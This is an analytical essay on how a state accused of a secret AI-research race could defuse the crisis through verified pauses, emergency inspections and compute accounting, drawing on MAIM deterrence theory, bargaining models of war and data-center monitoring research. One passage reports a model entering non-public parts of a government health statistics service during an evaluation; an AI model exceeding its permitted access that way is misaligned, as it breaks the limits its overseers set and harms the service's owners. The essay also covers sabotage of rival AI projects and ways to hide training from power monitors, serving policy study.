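# Verified pauses and emergency inspections as ways out of an international crisis over advanced AI

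## What an AI standoff is and what the accused could offer

An AI standoff is a crisis in which one state (the accuser) comes to believe that a rival (the accused) is close to a runaway advance in artificial intelligence, and threatens sabotage or force unless the rival stops. It resembles several crises of the nuclear age, when governments had to decide whether to bomb, blockade or invade a country over weapons they could not fully see. In some of those crises, the accused state or a stronger patron found an off-ramp, an offer that let both sides step back without surrendering. The offer was often to let outsiders inspect.

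In a hypothetical AI standoff, state A's intelligence agencies report that AI systems now do most of the AI research in state B. Their evidence is patchy: satellite pictures of two new data centers, some intercepted messages between engineers, a run of surprisingly good models, and a defector who worked on something else. A tells B privately that it will disable the data centers in two weeks unless the work stops. B answers that the buildings serve ordinary customers and that its AI helps with research only as much as everyone else's does. B may be lying, or it may be telling the truth and have no quick way to prove it.

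### Why A might be afraid

A's fear rests on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. People still set much of the pace of research at AI companies. They think of experiments, write code and judge results, though they already hand part of this work to their own models.

Simple arithmetic shows why the size of that part matters. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the research and does it almost instantly, while the human staff all move to what is left. Research then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before. That is twice as fast with half the work automated, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the acceleration comes between automating "a great deal" of the work and automating "nearly all" of it, and an outsider may find it hard to tell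 those two apart.

The formula surely overstates the effect, because even clever experimenters need chips and time, AI systems do not work instantly, and new ideas may get harder to find. But a smaller effect would be enough to alarm A. If B's research ran at ten times its old speed, a delay of about five weeks would give B what used to be a year of progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of danger from a lead like B's. A state might gain weapons that let it subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear forces intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that works. Even if A had nuclear weapons, they would then no longer protect it.

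### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The same work presents a theory that explains A's threat. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive whether or not that state keeps control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would endanger the rivals. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively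 easy, so MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The nuclear analogy is loose because under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, while under MAIM it threatens to act before any attack, based on what it thinks it knows about another state's research. That makes MAIM more like a threat to bomb a suspected weapons plant. The threatening state must also promise to leave its rival alone if the rival holds back. It can keep that promise only if it can tell whether the rival is holding back or hiding its work. If it can't, the rival gains nothing by holding back and might as well race in secret.

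To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spell out their escalation ladders (the steps by which they would respond), build AI infrastructure far from cities, and allow transparency into data centers. To counter terrorists and smugglers, they separately want states to monitor chip shipments, track inventories, and use chips that can report their location. An accused superpower could use the same records to help clear itself.

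They also sort the work ahead into "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear test of success, and "wicked" problems, which stay open-ended. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as tame. The wicked problems include setting thresholds, signaling intent, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date as AI changes. By their account, then, the attack is easier to prepare than the rest, and a state that has prepared only the attack will have few other options in a crisis.

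### Three offers, two things to prove

B could offer a monitored halt, which is a stop to specified AI work that outsiders are allowed to check. The halt's effect depends heavily on which work it covers. Training makes or improves a model, and the largest runs occupy many thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to operate an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, including research. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a large collection of capable agents to a skilled workforce, whose size depends on how many chips there are to run it. So a halt to training alone might not reassure A, because B could still have a hundred thousand agents searching for a better training method to use when the halt ends. A halt to all inference, however, would switch off the AI services that B's hospitals,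 banks and offices use.

B could also offer an emergency inspection, an on-site visit agreed during the crisis and outside any standing treaty routine. It differs from a challenge inspection, which one party to a treaty can demand of another at short notice. Inspectors might enter a data center or laboratory, read logs, question staff and see what the agents are working on, but only at sites someone has thought to send them to.

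Finally, B could offer compute accounting. It would hand over a list of its AI chips and the work they do, and outsiders would check the list against other evidence. The list would have to cover chips outside B's borders. In November 2026 the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

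Whatever B offers has to show A that B's declared sites, the facilities it has disclosed, are doing what B says they are, and that B has no hidden AI project elsewhere. Good evidence about declared sites reveals little about hidden ones, since a cheat would keep the declared sites clean. A halt and an inspection mostly provide evidence about sites A already knows about. Compute accounting comes closest to showing that there is no hidden project. It starts with all the chips B has ever obtained, subtracts those lost or scrapped and those in use at declared sites, and checks how many are left. The weak point is the starting total. A can look up what foreign firms sold to B, but those records leave out chips B makes at home, and China, for one, is trying to build its own chip supply.

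B could idle a known data center within hours, but reconciling years of chip purchases could take far longer. Some researchers have therefore proposed interim deals, which are short, imperfect agreements meant to give the parties time to reach better verified ones.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Such a crisis is most likely between the United States and China, which took some first steps toward resuming talks on AI in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes government talks in Geneva in May 2024 and a joint affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima later that year that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the administration in Washington changed. Official talks then lapsed for two years, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new dialogue,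 as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but chip export controls were not up for negotiation, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During that month's trade talks, the two sides also held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Within a week of Bessent's proposal, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel.

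ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Each provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump prefers the term. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

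Neither government has said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out this gap the morning after the announcement. It remained on November 17, when EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The EconoTimes article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. As an example of an accident that could cause trouble, it reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese and the accident had happened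 during a tense month, Beijing might not have trusted the explanation.

In the standoff between A and B, B could use a channel like this to make its offer. The channel could do little to settle the dispute, because it carries only what a government chooses to report about its own models, and A's complaint is that B is withholding information.

There is little public information about the November round. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On November 10 Bessent said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the US side expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation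 and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on November 19, but neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor the account Bessent gave on returning home mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

By the American account, Shenzhen did produce a pledge. Bessent said both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but its account did not mention military operations. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge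 of military AI* (2026). Even a detailed version would cover only the use of AI in war, and A is worried about AI research.

The September announcements give neither country the right to enter the other's laboratories, see its chip records or check what it reports over the channel. In a standoff, Washington and Beijing would have to settle who may visit, where, and what the visitors may see after a threat had already been made. Habits from other negotiations could slow this down. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned from its recent dealings with Washington to keep its promises "step by step" and never all at once (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). That approach may be sensible in a dispute over soybeans, but an accuser who thinks five weeks are worth a year would probably see it as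 stalling.

### Four questions for the historical cases

Governments have faced versions of this problem over missiles in Cuba, a suspected nuclear site in North Korea, chemical weapons in Syria, and weapons programs in Iraq and Iran. Those crises can be compared with one over AI by asking the same four questions about each.

- **How long did it take from the offer to the first evidence?** The clock starts when the accused state or its patron makes the offer, and stops when outsiders first have something they can check for themselves. A signed agreement does not stop it.
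- **What did the checks cover?** This means which places and which activities, and whether they reached beyond the sites the accused had declared.
- **What did the checks miss?** Often the answer came only years later, from captured files, defectors or a second round of inspections, so the accuser had to decide without it.
- **Did the accuser hold off?** An accuser may hold off for reasons that have nothing to do with the inspectors' findings, and may also attack after they have found nothing, so the reasons matter as much as the outcome.

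## How an accuser decides whether to accept an offer

State A will accept B's offer if it expects to do better by holding off than by striking. That depends partly on facts about B that A can't see, and partly on what B will do once it is stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats these as separate causes of war. Fearon argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be some deal that both would prefer to war. If rational leaders fight anyway, something must have kept them from finding that deal or from trusting it.

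### Missing information

States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had a much better picture of both armies, but they couldn't settle the disagreement by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

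B has a similar difficulty being believed, because it would deny having a secret AI project whether or not it had one. An inspection can help because A no longer has to take B's word.

### Promises that stop binding

Fearon's other cause of war would remain even if A knew everything about B. In his model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. Suppose a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay, so that holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. Suppose also that A has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance from the next period on, and that fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.5.

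If A fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 0.5, or 4.5. If it waits, B can give it at most everything this period, which is worth 1. After that B will be stronger and will leave A just enough to keep it from fighting, 0.05 a period. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.45 to A, so it attacks. An even split in every period would have given A 5 and spared both sides a war, but B can't commit to it.

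In general, A attacks when δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here w₁ and w₂ are B's chances of winning a war now and later, c is A's cost of fighting, and δ is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a one-period delay. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005.

Nobody is lying in this model, and A doesn't even expect B to attack it. A fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise Austria that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger it would have pushed anyway, and everyone knew it. (He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, which Powell (2006) argues are really commitment problems as well.)

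An inspection of B's laboratories can't show what B will do with them next year. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both of Fearon's causes of war to superintelligence and thinks the commitment problem contributes more to the danger.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the case where the United States is the state that others fear. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today might look trivial once it had overwhelming AI, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it had the lead. Leaders and their aims also change. But Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use that advantage to threaten their survival. Some rivals may also expect to catch up, so the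 reassurance would only have to last until they do.

They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it hard or impossible for a state to threaten its rivals' survival later. Fearon makes the related point that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. B might therefore do better to offer a limit on what it can build, checked by inspection, than inspection alone.

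Continued inspection can also partly replace a promise not to restart work. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to make military investments. If a rival can see such a decision, it can deter the investment by threatening preventive war, and peace holds. If it can't, the investing state may be tempted to present the finished result as a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. A secret AI project is plausibly such an investment, since someone must decide to commit chips to it. A would not need to trust B if it could see work restarting and still stop it. This arrangement would fail once B's lead was so large that A's threat was no longer credible.

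*Hedging for Better Bets*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents a more hopeful model in which the declining state doesn't know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. If the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, a hostile rival has less to gain by faking cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, that evidence is enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large. For A, this might mean accepting B's offer while keeping its chip export controls.

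### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B has a hidden project, and that inspectors would find such a project half the time. In 100 such cases, B would have a hidden project in 60, and inspectors would find it in 30 of those. The other 30 would look clean, as would the 40 in which B had no hidden project. A clean result therefore lowers A's estimate from 60 percent to 30/70, or about 43 percent.

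If p is A's belief before the inspection and d is the chance that inspectors would find a project that exists, A's belief after a clean inspection is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p at 0.6 and d at 0.9, the belief falls to 0.13.

How low A's belief must fall depends on what A stands to lose. Suppose A would lose 30 from a strike, counting retaliation and diplomatic damage, and 100 from a successful secret project in B. The expected loss from holding off is 100 times A's belief, so A holds off when that belief is below 0.3. If the belief starts at 0.6, getting it that low takes a d of about 0.71. The required d is about 0.36 if the belief starts at 0.4, and about 0.95 if it starts at 0.9.

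To find a hidden project, inspectors have to go to the right place and recognize what they see there. If they have an even chance of reaching the site and a 90 percent chance of recognizing the project once there, d, the chance that they find it, is only 0.45. If they visit only declared sites, d is close to zero for a project hidden elsewhere, and A's belief stays near 0.6.

Repeat visits help if they are independent. Two inspections that would each catch half of all hidden projects would together catch three quarters, which is enough to bring A's belief down to 0.27. But if both teams work from the same incomplete list of buildings, the second visit adds very little.

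The rule rests on some strong simplifications, including that a strike always works. If a strike worked only 60 percent of the time, A would not strike at any belief below 0.5, and a d of one third would be enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An accuser who agreed with him should be much easier to satisfy.

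The rule also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. If they wrongly accused an innocent B 20 percent of the time, about one in six findings would be false, so a finding would not be proof. A clean result would also reassure A less, because some innocent cases would no longer come out clean. A clean result from the inspection with a d of 0.71 would leave A's belief at 0.35, above the threshold.

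The loss of 100 that A's leaders fear matters as much as anything the inspectors do. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against such a power. If A's leaders agreed and lowered their estimate from 100 to 40, they would hold off without any inspection, because a 60 percent chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of only 24.

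In the same collection, though, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. Evidence that B has no secret project might not satisfy an accuser that wants to preserve its monopoly.

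### Evidence that arrives too late

The calculation so far assumes that the inspection takes no time. Let r be the chance that a project, if there is one, gets beyond the reach of a strike before the inspectors report. If it does, A loses 100. Otherwise, A loses 30 if the inspectors find the project and A strikes, and 100 if they miss it. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.9, A's expected loss is 22.2 + 37.8r if it waits and 30 if it strikes today, so waiting is better only if r is below about 0.21.

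Even inspectors who never missed anything would raise that limit only to 0.29. If A thinks a hidden project has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, it will not wait for any inspection. If d is just 0.71, an inspection has an expected cost of 30 even with no delay, so A has no reason to wait even a day for it.

An early inspection can therefore do more to prevent a strike than a later, more accurate one. If inspectors would catch three projects in four and report while r is still 0.02, A's expected loss from waiting is about 29, so it waits. If they would catch nine in ten but report when r has reached 0.25, the expected loss is almost 32, so A strikes. A monitored halt could help B by slowing the rise in r, but only if the suspected project needs the data centers that the halt covers.

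### Why an innocent state might refuse

An innocent B might refuse full inspection, even though the arithmetic suggests it should accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But it also reveals other things, such as where a base is weak, and if the monitoring state learns enough, it would rather attack than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the openness needed to reassure the monitoring state is more than the other state can safely allow.

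Without that side effect, the two states in Coe and Vaynman's model can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman use this result to answer Debs and Monteiro, who had argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no weapons programs. They reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility for far less than the war cost. But Saddam Hussein lived in some of the palaces that needed inspecting, and the office in charge of hiding weapons work also protected him. He had good reason to fear that inspectors would help the Americans overthrow him.

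High-level American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, which was not absurd. How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. Suppose a guilty B would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time. If an innocent B would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises A's belief that B is guilty from 0.6 to 0.93. If an innocent B with secrets to protect would refuse half the time, A's belief rises only to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.3 for striking, A strikes in both cases, but with a threshold of 0.8 it strikes only in the first.

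The historical cases that Coe and Vaynman review mostly fit their model. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could see the work. They never limited aircraft, since factories could switch from civilian to military planes and checking compliance would have meant letting foreigners into them. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had.

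In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. It reached agreement with the Soviet Union in 1987, after narrowing the idea to one Soviet production plant. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others.

AI looks more like the aircraft than the battleships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general difficulty of limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they put AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking would mean prying into both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards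 making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. That might help with weapons, but it would do less for A, because AI research could look civilian right up to the end.

Inspecting an AI laboratory would also be unusually risky for B. The research methods that would show whether B's AI was improving itself are the ones A would most like to copy, and a tour of a data center could help A plan the strike. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether the state is complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the monitor.

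### Can A see enough from outside?

Some of A's evidence will come from national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies heavily on these tools, because a state that threatens sabotage has to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks they are too weak for this. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but he writes that China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and Washington might mistake that for a race to superintelligence. A better algorithm might also produce a leap without much new hardware. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 after its developers had spent much less than their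 American competitors.

He also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, that the work is spread across many companies and sites, and that spying itself may raise tensions, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work. Some of these problems would lower d, others would raise r, and the chip stockpile is a false alarm. A frightened accuser then has to choose between waiting for clearer evidence and attacking on the evidence it has. If each side expects the other to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

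Arnold expects spying to be easier for China than for the United States, because American labs are less secure and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also assumes that China is good at spying and will track American progress closely. So Beijing might need less from an American offer than Washington would need from a Chinese one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would cause these problems with or without a doctrine of sabotage. They argue that a credible threat gives states a reason to accept verification they would otherwise resist, so visibility could improve over time. They also say that most projections allow months to years between handing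 research over to AI and reaching superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond. They don't think states need exact redlines, because continuing talks and lesser acts of sabotage can show a rival where the limits are.

They are probably right that the race would be dangerous anyway, but that doesn't much help an accuser in the middle of a crisis, who has to use whatever visibility exists that week. The months-to-years estimate helps B's offer only if A notices early, and Arnold fears that A would notice late. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. He expects progress to come gradually and unevenly, which would make any single moment less frightening. He proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States protect its own by hardening,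 dispersing and concealing parts of them.

Concealment would protect a state from attack, but it would also make inspectors less likely to find a hidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardens its AI development and dismisses demands for transparency gives its rivals "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. If B followed Mazarr's advice on concealment while A reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja, A could take B's precautions as proof of guilt.

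## A halt at known data centers and how outsiders could check it

### What would have to stop

B's quickest offer is to stop work at the data centers A already knows about. B would first have to say which work it means, because making a new AI model involves several kinds. Developers begin with pretraining, a large run that teaches a model to predict text. Later-stage training, much of it reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), teaches it to write code, solve problems and act as an agent. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find methods worth using at full scale. AI agents may do part of that research, and their work counts as inference.

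A halt that covers only pretraining may achieve very little. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei says the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend), and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

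The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research during the delay. For example, a company might postpone a 30-week project by six weeks and use that time to find a method that lets the project run 1.2 times as fast. The project would then take 25 weeks and finish one week late.

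Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. If it did so throughout the period when AI takes over research, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

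Some developers want to pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game such a limit, and they prefer other ways of pacing.

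This gap would matter to A, because a model that B had already pretrained could keep getting better at research throughout the halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat restrictions on training, later-stage training and inference as three separate capacities that governments may need. They write that if dangerous systems already exist, the work has to focus on inference. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built under current conditions to kill everyone.

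### Three grades of halt

B could switch its chips off and let outsiders seal them. It could keep them running but restrict them to inference. Or it could let them do any permitted work that it declares and outsiders monitor. The choice decides what actually stops:

| Work at the site | Chips off and sealed | Inference only | Monitored workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Stop | Stop, if the restriction holds | Stop, if the rules ban them |
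| Later-stage training | Stops | Small runs may continue | Depends on the rules |
| Small experiments | Stop | Many may continue | Depends on the rules |
| AI agents doing research | Stop | Continue | Depends on whether anyone can recognize research |
| Services for customers | Stop | Continue | Continue |

### Chips switched off and sealed

A shutdown is the easiest halt to check. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts, more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume a peak of 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including a fixed overhead, which would put the site at 110 megawatts. A drop from either figure to almost nothing would be hard to miss.

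Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which the cooling plant has to remove. A could therefore check for the shutdown from outside the building by monitoring the electricity supply and looking for cooling equipment that has gone cold. It would have to allow for on-site generators, which don't show up on the grid.

On-site inspectors could do better. They would count the chips against B's list, watch staff cut the power to each row of servers, and put numbered seals on the switches and doors. They would then set up cameras and clamp their own meter to the incoming cables. None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start inspections, chip counts and cameras immediately, and Barnett and colleagues give periodic inspections and continuous monitoring their highest rating for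 technological readiness.

A power meter alone would leave some room for error. Suppose the sealed site still needs about 5 megawatts for lights, pumps and security, and outsiders can only estimate that figure to within 1 megawatt. About 700 chips could then run undetected, which is why the seals and the count also matter.

Sealing a building would not reveal chips that B had moved out before the count or never declared. B's staff would keep their knowledge and could run copies of its models elsewhere. B's customers would lose the services the site provided, so the halt might be hard to sustain for more than a few weeks.

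The same meter is much less useful if the site stays on. B could replace some of its customer traffic with a training run and keep the meter reading at 140 megawatts. Training at full speed tends to draw more power on average than serving customers, but B could offset this by using fewer chips.

### Chips restricted to inference

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates. Inference needs far less traffic, because a group of chips can hold a complete model and send out little more than text. An outsider could therefore leave the chips running and restrict the connections between groups of them. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising, and give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

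Training takes far more outside bandwidth than serving customers, as some made-up but plausible numbers illustrate. A group that produces 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out 0.4 megabytes a second. Suppose a training run spread across many groups must pass one terabyte of updates through each group's outside link at every step. At 0.4 megabytes a second, a single step would take 29 days. Even if inspectors allowed ten times as much traffic, to leave a margin for B's customers, a step would take almost three days, and a large run needs a great many steps.

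To set this up, inspectors would trace the cables between groups, remove or replace the fast ones, seal the spare ports and measure what still passes through the remaining links. They would need to enter the building but not to read any code, which makes the arrangement easier for B to accept. Scher and Thiergart think the arrangement would probably take only minor changes to existing technology.

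The restriction relies on slow links to hinder training, and they will hinder it less if developers find ways to train a model in scattered groups of chips that rarely exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. A group of 128 fast chips can also run small experiments and some later-stage training. Most importantly for A, the restriction does not stop research agents. A site with 100,000 chips would contain about 780 such groups, each of which could run agents day and night.

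Chips that can only do inference would remove some of these problems, but Barnett and colleagues rate this idea as needing significant work. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that today's specialized inference chips would probably be inefficient at pretraining, but that a determined state might use them for it anyway. In any case, B can't replace 100,000 chips during a crisis.

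Outsiders could try to recognize training from a site's power draw, without touching the cables. In a typical large run, the chips all compute and then all slow down to exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and tested it on simulated data centers. In five-minute stretches, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, and it raised false alarms in 1 percent of stretches without training. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill isn't detailed enough.

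They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the program over five-minute stretches, concealing training in up to 73 percent of them. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs hidden this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding the rhythm needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train equally good models.

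The method's main weakness for use in a real crisis is that all the power data came from a simulation. It would fail if enough energy storage between the chips and the meter smoothed out the site's demand, and some other kinds of work have a similar rhythm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute stretch, a site that followed every rule would trigger about three alarms a day, which A might not tolerate.

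### Chips running under monitored workloads

If B wants to keep all of its permitted work going, outsiders have to check what the chips are doing. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. B declares every job, including the model, code and data it uses and how many chip-hours it takes.
2. B gives the outsiders digital fingerprints of its records as it makes them, so that it can't quietly change a record afterwards.
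3. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, provide a second record.
4. The outsiders pick pieces of the declared work at random and have a computer that both sides trust run them again.
5. They add up the chip-hours they can account for and compare the total with what the site could have done.

Researchers have built or designed parts of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps that would record the traffic on every link between a data center and the outside world. A secure cluster could use the recordings to check the site's declared inference without showing A the plain text. Taps at the edge would not directly prevent secret work inside, but they would make the results harder to take out. Taps on the internal network could capture the computation itself.

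Repeating a large run in full would be very expensive, so outsiders would check samples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that saves a model's intermediate states between blocks of layers. A protected computing environment can then rerun one block at one step and compare the result with the saved states. The system is meant to let customers check a company's work on a proprietary model, which is a less adversarial setting than an international crisis.

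Random sampling works well against a cheat who falsifies many records, but less well against one who falsifies only a few. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and outsiders check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Checking 300 records gives them a 95 percent chance if 1 percent of the records are false, but only a 26 percent chance if 0.1 percent are.

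Sampling can't find work that B left out of its records, so the outsiders also add up the chip-hours. In a week, 100,000 chips provide 16.8 million chip-hours. If the outsiders can account for 95 percent of them, the missing 5 percent would equal 5,000 chips running all week. Some of that gap would have innocent causes, because chips wait for data, break down and sit idle between jobs.

The trusted computer is also a problem, because it has to be secure enough that B will let its models run on it, and A has to believe its results. Scher and Thiergart call the need for such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because the same model can give slightly different results each time unless its operators control for that.

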